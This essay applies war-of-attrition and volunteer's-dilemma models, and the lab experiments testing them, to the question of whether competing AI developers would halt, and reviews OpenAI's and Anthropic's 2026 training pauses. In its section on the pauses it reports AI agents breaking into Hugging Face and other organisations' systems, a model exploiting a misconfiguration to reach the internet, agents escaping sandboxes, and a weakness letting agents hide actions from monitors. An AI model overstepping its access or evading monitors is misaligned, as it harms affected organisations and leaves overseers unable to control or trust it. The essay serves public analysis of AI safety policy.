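The EU can bind every provider at once by banning a type of system. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Because that ban targets what a system produces, halting the most advanced systems would need a new rule, which still wouldn't reach systems that companies run outside the EU.

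The voluntary White House accord gives the American government no power to order a halt. All six companies that signed it are American, so a federal law could stop them on the same day, but it wouldn't bind developers in China. Likewise, a Chinese law wouldn't bind the American companies.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in their name for the technology: Washington calls it "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. In November, before a trip to China, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep humans in control and alert each other to serious incidents, according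 to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Meeting these aims would not let either government stop a system in the other country.

The channel could still make warnings more useful. In the example with warnings at 4% a month, the chance of disaster would be 36% instead of 33% if the companies learned of only half the incidents. For the channel to help, each government would have to report incidents honestly and pass the other's reports on to its own companies.

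Only a treaty between the two governments could halt American and Chinese developers together. If developers took talks as a sign that a treaty was coming, and expected it to treat them all equally well, each would have less reason to halt in the meantime.

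## Do people in experiments wait as the models predict?

Nobody knows exactly what each French party would have lost by accepting its opponents' taxes in 1923, so we can't tell whether the delay was as long as the theory predicts. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate how long each participant should hold out according to the theory and compare that with what the participant does.

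### How long two people hold out

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, ran an experiment close to the two-rival model. At two American universities, 190 people played 20 rounds each, with a new partner every time. Each round began with both players in a market on their screens, where each earned 100 points a second. Either could leave at any moment but couldn't return, and the one who stayed then earned 400 points a second. In half the sessions, a player who left earned a fixed amount per second outside the market. The computer chose this amount at random for each player and showed it only to them. In the other sessions, the private amount was a running cost that players paid while they stayed. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

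The random ending represents the disaster because it ends all further earnings, although players kept the points they already had. The experiment tests Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which two firms each know only their own costs. If the private amounts range from 95 to 405, the model implies that a player who would earn 250 outside should leave after about 30 seconds.

Participants left at almost exactly the predicted times, with a median difference of zero between prediction and behaviour. In the last ten rounds of each session, the player with the higher private amount, who lost less by leaving, left first 76% of the time. The other player left first 18% of the time, and in 6% the round ended before anyone left. Oprea and colleagues counted only rounds that lasted long enough for the predicted exit, so the 6% doesn't show how often a disaster would come first. When the two private amounts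 were far apart, the player with the higher one almost always left first.

The experiment also tested what happens when some rivals have no reason to leave. In half of the sessions the private amounts ranged from 40 to 460, so about one player in seven did better in the shared market than outside it, compared with about one in sixty in the other sessions. The model predicts that ordinary players leave sooner when they are more likely to face such a rival. For example, a player who would earn 250 outside should leave after 23 seconds instead of 30. Contests did end sooner in the sessions with more of these rivals. Whether staying reduced a player's points or only kept them from earning more outside made no measurable difference.

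The evidence is weakest for long contests. Because a round ends when one player leaves or time runs out, Oprea and colleagues could estimate leaving times only for about two-thirds of players, those with the highest private amounts. They learned much less about the most stubborn players, who matter most for the risk of disaster.

In a German experiment, people gave up sooner than the theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 participants in Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100 points, worth 50 euro cents. Each second cost both players money, and each knew only their own rate, which in the main version was between 2.2 and 4.4 points. The theory predicts that a player who pays 3.3 points a second will hold out for about 18 seconds.

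In the live version, participants watched the seconds and the costs rise on a screen and pressed a button to give up. In the typed version, they entered their longest wait in advance, and the computer settled the contest at once. The theory predicts the same waits in both versions. In the typed version, people chose waits about 8% shorter than predicted, which could be chance. In the live version, they waited about 18% less than predicted, which is unlikely to be chance. The two sides together also spent 21% less on the contest than the theory predicts.

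Hörisch and Kirchkamp could rule out tacit cooperation as an explanation for the short waits, because people who met the same partner six times in a row gave up no sooner than people who changed partners every round. Behaviour also didn't move towards the prediction over the 24 rounds. Risk aversion should make people give up sooner in both versions, so it doesn't explain why a live contest ends sooner, and Hörisch and Kirchkamp say they don't know what does.

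If AI companies also waited 18% less than the two-rival model predicts, each would halt at a rate of about 3.7% a month instead of 3%. The chance of disaster would then be about 21% instead of 25%, so an error of this size changes the model's answer only a little. The shorter waits are still surprising, because people usually bid more than predicted in a closely related game in which the winner also pays their full bid. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier experiments on that game, four of which found this overbidding.

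*Wars of attrition in experimental duopoly markets* (Phillips and Mason, 1997) looked at whether people start such a contest at all. Pairs of identical sellers chose how much to produce in each round, without knowing when the experiment would end. A seller whose total profits fell below zero had to leave, and the other carried on as a monopolist. When fixed costs were low, the sellers didn't start price wars. When fixed costs were high, they kept output high and profits low until one went bankrupt. Because the loser was forced out rather than choosing to quit, the experiment doesn't test how long people wait. It does suggest that rivals are less inclined to drive each other out when both can make a decent profit.

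### Volunteering before time runs out

When everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the theory can predict who should give way. *Volunteering a Public Service* (Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, 2001) tested this with groups of three, in which one volunteer pays a private cost to coordinate the group and all three benefit. The game has several equilibria, but only one remains if players ignore threats that nobody would carry out. In that equilibrium, a particular member volunteers immediately, much as company A halts on the first day when a distant deadline is certain.

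Participants didn't behave as the theory predicts. According to Oprea and colleagues, the predicted volunteer came forward only 41% of the time, not much more than the one in three expected from a lottery. Groups also waited, although the theory predicts that the game should end at once. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't predict what the others would do and tried to earn as much as they could given that uncertainty. This explanation fitted most of their data well.

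People therefore followed the theory more closely when they knew only their own payoffs than when they knew everyone's. This may be because a player with private information needs only a rough sense of when waiting has stopped being worthwhile. In the three-person game, the predicted volunteer has to work out that they should be the one to volunteer and believe that the other two have worked this out too.

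*Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on volunteering at work, in which 150 students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds in anonymous groups of three. Each group had two minutes per round to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each member got $1. If somebody did, the volunteer got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each.

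Waiting cost nothing until the last moment, so the theory predicts that everyone will wait until then, and most people did. Two-thirds of the volunteers came forward in the last two seconds. Nobody volunteered in 16% of rounds, about a third of the roughly 46% that the theory predicts. Diekmann's formula gives 65% for these payoffs because it assumes that everyone who volunteers pays the cost, but here the computer picked one volunteer to pay if several clicked at once.

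With practice, people became more willing to risk waiting for somebody else to volunteer. The failure rate rose from 12% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. When Babcock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 117 people in all-male and all-female sessions, it rose from 10% to 29%. Over the same rounds, the share of volunteers who waited until the last two seconds grew from 69% to 83%.

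The payoffs were the same for everyone, but in mixed groups women volunteered an average of 3.4 times in ten rounds and men 2.3 times. In single-sex sessions, both volunteered about 2.7 times. Babcock and colleagues attribute the gap to expectations rather than to women being more willing to volunteer. People in mixed groups expect women to step forward, so men hold back and women see that the task will probably fall to them.

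This is good evidence that a visible difference can decide who gives way even if it is unrelated to the payoffs. It also fits the prediction that the rivals of an AI developer known for caution would be slower to halt.

Babcock and colleagues then added a fourth person, who saw photographs of the three others and had to ask one of them to volunteer. The fourth person earned $2 if somebody volunteered and $1 otherwise. The request didn't change anyone's payoffs, and the person asked was free to ignore it, but 65.5% of those who were asked volunteered, compared with 14% of those who weren't. Groups found a volunteer 93.5% of the time. A third of the volunteers came forward within ten seconds, and only 40% waited until the last two seconds.

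The photographs may have helped too, since players in the earlier sessions never learned who was in their group. But being asked clearly matters, because asked and unasked players saw the same photographs. The fourth person asked a given woman 39% of the time and a given man 27%, so the requests went more often to women, who already did more than their share.

### Do larger groups fail more often?

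*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested Diekmann's predictions about group size with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as he predicted. But larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, contrary to his prediction.

A larger experiment, in which participants played only once, had a similar result. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia so that 648 people could play in groups of up to about 100. Everyone got €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. The table compares the results for three of the group sizes with the predictions of Diekmann's formula.

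| Group size | Cost to each volunteer | Predicted share who volunteer | Actual share | Predicted chance of no volunteer | Groups with no volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% of 33 groups |
| 3 | €8 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 59% of 32 groups |
| 15 | €5 | 5% | 20% | 48% | none of 6 |
| 15 | €8 | 2% | 11% | 79% | none of 6 |
| 103 | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | none (one group) |
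| 92 | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | none (one group) |

The formula predicts well for groups of three, especially at the lower cost. Raising the cost nearly doubled the failure rate in those groups, which supports the claim that the risk depends on how much of the benefit the volunteer keeps. In the larger groups, people volunteered far more often than the formula predicts, and the cost made no clear difference to how many did.

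There were too few large groups to measure their failure rate. If each person volunteers with a probability of 11%, a group of 15 will have no volunteer about 17% of the time. At that rate, six groups would all succeed roughly one time in three. A true failure rate of 17% is therefore quite possible, but a rate of 79% isn't.

Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern by adding randomness to the theory. People usually choose the better option, but sometimes they choose the other one by mistake or for reasons that the payoffs leave out. In equilibrium, nearly everybody in a group of 100 must be almost certain not to volunteer. If even a few people in a hundred volunteer for reasons of their own, a group that size will nearly always have a volunteer. Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others.

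Extra volunteers are wasteful but much better than none. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid €5 each when one would have been enough. The group still earned 78% more than the average in equilibrium, where half of such groups get nothing.

Kopányi-Peuker also reviews earlier work. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) gave groups of nine a fixed time to find a volunteer, and people came forward earlier than the theory predicts. Murnighan and colleagues (1993) asked students whether they would volunteer in imaginary situations, and more said they would when the group needed more volunteers. This agrees with the waiting game in which several companies must halt, where each company halts faster as the number of halts needed rises. But the students had no money at stake, and saying that one would volunteer is easier than doing it.

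These results suggest that having more AI developers is less harmful than the theory predicts. Going from three companies to ten might lower the risk if one halt is enough and each company has some chance of halting for reasons outside the model, such as its founder's convictions. If five of the ten must halt, one unusually cautious company barely helps.

### What a laboratory leaves out

All of these experiments used small sums. The prize in Mannheim was 50 cents, and a volunteer in Pittsburgh gave up 75 cents. In theory only the ratios between the payoffs matter, but none of these experiments can test that. People may be generous with 75 cents because it hardly matters to them, and Babcock and colleagues note that concern for others would easily explain why their groups succeeded so often. If the directors of a company give less weight to outsiders than students give to the strangers in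 their group, the company will wait longer than the students did.

No participant could suffer an irreversible loss either. When a round ended badly, the next one began within seconds. Oprea and colleagues gave players who paid running costs 25,000 points to start each round and removed anyone who ran out, which happened only three times. They based their results on the last ten rounds of each session, after everyone had played ten. A company that shares the risk of an AI disaster gets no such practice rounds, and practice might not help, since the groups in Pittsburgh failed more often as they gained experience.

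The short waits in Mannheim may not carry over to AI companies, because the participants could watch their costs rise and companies can't see the risk growing in the same way. If people gave up early because they could see their costs, which Hörisch and Kirchkamp couldn't establish, companies would be more likely to wait too long.

Researchers can also have language models play these games, with any payoffs, as many times as they like. This would show how a given model responds to a given description of the game. Agreement with the theory would be weak evidence about how people or firms behave, because a model has no money or company to lose and its training data may include the textbook solution. The tests would be more informative about a company or government that took advice from AI agents on when to halt.

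Participants in these experiments were also mostly strangers who couldn't talk to each other, and each decided alone by pressing a button. AI developers know one another and argue in public, and in most companies several people have a say over a halt. Some of them, such as investors, don't bear the same risk as the staff.

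## What have AI developers done while asking each other to stop?

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly told one another what would make them stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work, so we can compare what they asked of rivals with what they did alone.

### Offers that depended on everyone else

At Davos in January, the heads of two laboratories said they would favour a pause if everyone joined it. By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that the company would never have to keep its word, because at least one rival was sure to refuse.

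Such offers also don't show which game the companies are playing, because a company could sincerely make them in chicken, a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

During those same months, Anthropic held back Mythos regardless of what anyone else did. It did so for four months, longer than any of the training pauses described below, but the model was already finished and Anthropic could still build the next one.

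### The July incidents and OpenAI's first pause

In mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into three organisations' computer systems without permission during testing. More than 1,000 people in the technology industry then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to the AFP report *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026). The lab heads at Davos had also wanted everyone to slow down together.

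OpenAI moved first, and alone. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some of the work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it published a fuller account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two reasons for concern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had stopped several things:

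- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead.
- After the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any task that could execute code or reach the internet. It later let such tasks resume one at a time.
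- Much of the work on Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure computers.

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring system alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause whatever the model was doing. The rule applies regardless of what competitors are doing, but it depends on the monitoring working. AFP noted that OpenAI's research in 2025 had found that a model can learn to hide its intentions if it knows someone is reading its reasoning.

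ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry had to coordinate on shared safety standards but that his company had acted independently for now. He asked his rivals to join in. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up.

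The slowdown didn't last long. By 11 September, five weeks after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI had launched the model.

### September's appeals and the wider pause

That day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. Altman had told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Former researchers had been issuing public warnings, and some employees had resigned.

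In his first pacing essay, published the next day, 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work there.

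Altman replied within two days. He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The two men agreed on outside evaluators, who do little to reduce a company's lead, but neither offered to stop training.

On about 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In response, the company halted reinforcement learning on its most capable models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

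This pause came closest to switching off a running system, because it covered finished models as well as training. But it applied only inside the company, where a model is most likely to get out of a test environment.

During its pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders can check at least part of this account, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, and the Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier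 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders know less about whether OpenAI was ready to restart. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

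Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. Anthropic must have prepared the release well in advance and may not have known about the pause, even though the timing makes it look like the company was using its rival's halt to get ahead.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's answer

Anthropic first disclosed its own delay in the stock-market prospectus it filed on 26 October, saying it wanted to protect its weights better against theft. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time.

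Anthropic also held back the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal use of one advanced model for more testing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Rojas reported that the later group came from the teams that advance capabilities. Reassigning staff is harder to reverse quickly than the six-week training delay, and may slow Anthropic's next model more.

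Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called the rule a small first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

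At the same time, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. His company will wait two weeks on its own, but would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law bound its rivals too. That difference is the clearest measure in the record of how much competition shortens the time a developer will wait, although the 14-day wait is an experiment and lawmakers may never adopt the longer one.

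OpenAI answered the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed shared safety standards and limits that could change over time. They did not match Anthropic's delay with one of their own.

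| Who stopped | What stopped | For how long | Reason given | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible hacking abilities | OpenAI acted alone and asked for shared standards |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that safeguards worked | As above |
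| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Anthropic released a new model two days in |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment | OpenAI answered with proposals |

None of these pauses took a product away from customers. Each was short enough for the company to make up some of the lost time, and the company that began it also decided when to end it. They don't count as halts in the waiting game, so they can't show who would give way if a halt were hard to reverse.

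### Was anyone waiting for a rival?

No developer has halted for good, but this is weak evidence about whether any of them is considering it. In the numerical example with a monthly disaster risk of 2%, about two-thirds of contests would still be going after five months, roughly the time between the Hugging Face break-in and the start of December. A company that had never thought of halting would also have kept going.

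The companies' efforts to make their systems safer are more informative. In the two-rival model, a company expects a payoff of 6 whatever the monthly risk, so it would gain nothing by paying to lower that risk. Yet OpenAI accepted delays and high monitoring costs, and Anthropic gave up weeks of training to improve security.

Safety work makes more sense for a company that means to keep running. In the earlier example with an income of 0.06 a month and a risk of 0.8%, running until disaster is worth 7.5. If safety work cuts the risk to 0.6%, running is worth 10, and it would still be worth 8 if the work used up a fifth of the income. Amodei's November essay supports this reading. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and says that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". In the two-rival model a company can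 only run or halt, but Amodei describes a third option, which is to run more carefully.

A company that expected the government to stop everyone would also have a reason to lower the risk in the meantime. If an imposed halt is worth 9 and is twelve months away, cutting the monthly risk from 2% to 1% raises the value of waiting from about 7.1 to 8.0. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for shared standards. Amodei went further and said that only a law could ensure that every company complied, according to UA.News. Perhaps the two companies are waiting for Congress rather than for each other.

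Developers also have private reasons for caution, which the model leaves out. A developer whose agents break into somebody else's computers faces angry customers and legal claims long before any shared disaster. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations that its agents had been involved in unauthorised activity. It would have had good reason to fix its test environments even if it had no rivals.

The timing of the pauses also suggests that the companies were not each holding out for the other to stop. OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents or warnings inside OpenAI. Anthropic says it had no incident, and its decision to delay training came weeks after OpenAI had resumed. If each had been holding out, a halt by one should have made the other more willing to continue, and a company might have explained its refusal to stop by saying that its rival was about to. Neither did so in public, although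 a company counting on a rival to halt would be unwise to say so.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory predicts the reverse of chicken. When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and the companies they turned down then become interested in the practice. If halts worked this way, a company that stopped first would lead its rivals to stop instead of encouraging them to hold out. The theory has partly succeeded with outside evaluators. Altman backed independent auditors two days after Amodei's essay, and the White House accord later included a request for similar steps. But Altman could agree without giving up any revenue, and he had called for shared standards in August, before the essay appeared.

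Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy creates a second race, because Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and this pushes others to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says that the strategy still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on leading.

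### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

OpenAI's August pause was partly due to its Preparedness Framework, and Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. A rule like this can prevent a standoff by committing the company in advance to halt at a threshold, whatever its rivals are doing.

The weakness is that OpenAI also judges when it has reached the threshold and when it has met the conditions for resuming, so outsiders have to take its word on both. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

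Anthropic has published no threshold for its November delay. The newsletter writer who had mocked the June pledge noted that the new commitment at least no longer depends on rivals.

### Safety or commercial timing?

Sceptics have a reasonable case that the announcements suited the companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history. Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. The same newsletter writer says he can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. He also points out that the products that bring in money came out on schedule, with new versions of two models on 9 November.

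The prospectus also weakens the sceptics' case. More than three weeks before the shares began trading, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company that invented a delay to impress the market would be unlikely to list it as a risk. Commercial timing better explains when the essay was published than why Anthropic decided to delay.

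Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for some of the lost time.

OpenAI's motives in September are open to a similar doubt. While Altman was discussing a pause, heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free up chips for customers, so OpenAI may have had little to lose by showing restraint then. But the pause that followed had a specific trigger, and it ended as soon as OpenAI had fixed the flaws that its agents found. If OpenAI had mainly wanted the chips, it would have had no reason to end the pause so quickly.

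Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances outsiders can't easily see leave it little choice. This seems about right for both companies. Safety and commercial reasons can also coincide, since a developer whose systems keep breaking into other people's computers will lose customers.

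### Does competition with China rule out a halt?

Amodei objects to stopping mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He estimates that American models are, in most cases, no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so his objection still allows for short delays like the one Anthropic took.

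The objection that halting hands the technology to somebody the company fears is much stronger against a halt that is hard to reverse. In the two-rival model, it means that the payoff for halting first is very low. If that payoff were 1 instead of 6 and the payoff for outlasting the rival stayed at 10, each side would have only about a 0.2% chance of halting each month, and there would be an 82% chance that disaster came before either halted. Anyone who accepts the premise should therefore expect the race to be very dangerous, and not just conclude that stopping is out of the question.

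A halt by the American companies alone might still reduce the danger for a time. Suppose that the 2% monthly risk comes only from systems at today's American frontier, that every American company stops, and that Chinese developers continue and take 6 to 12 months to reach the same level. The risk disappears until they catch up and then returns. Over two years, the chance of disaster falls from 38% to 30% if the gap is six months, and to 21% if it is twelve. The American companies would lose their lead, and the figures assume that Chinese developers would be no more careless than the Americans.

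Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei draws the wrong conclusion from the short lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious.

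Amodei and Lifland disagree about which game the United States and China are in. An American pause would help China stop if it is an assurance game, but not if it is a game of chicken. Neither country has yet stopped long enough to find out which it is.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other means of holding China back. He supports three bills in Congress, including one on the security of advanced chips. If negotiations broke down and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down by other means.
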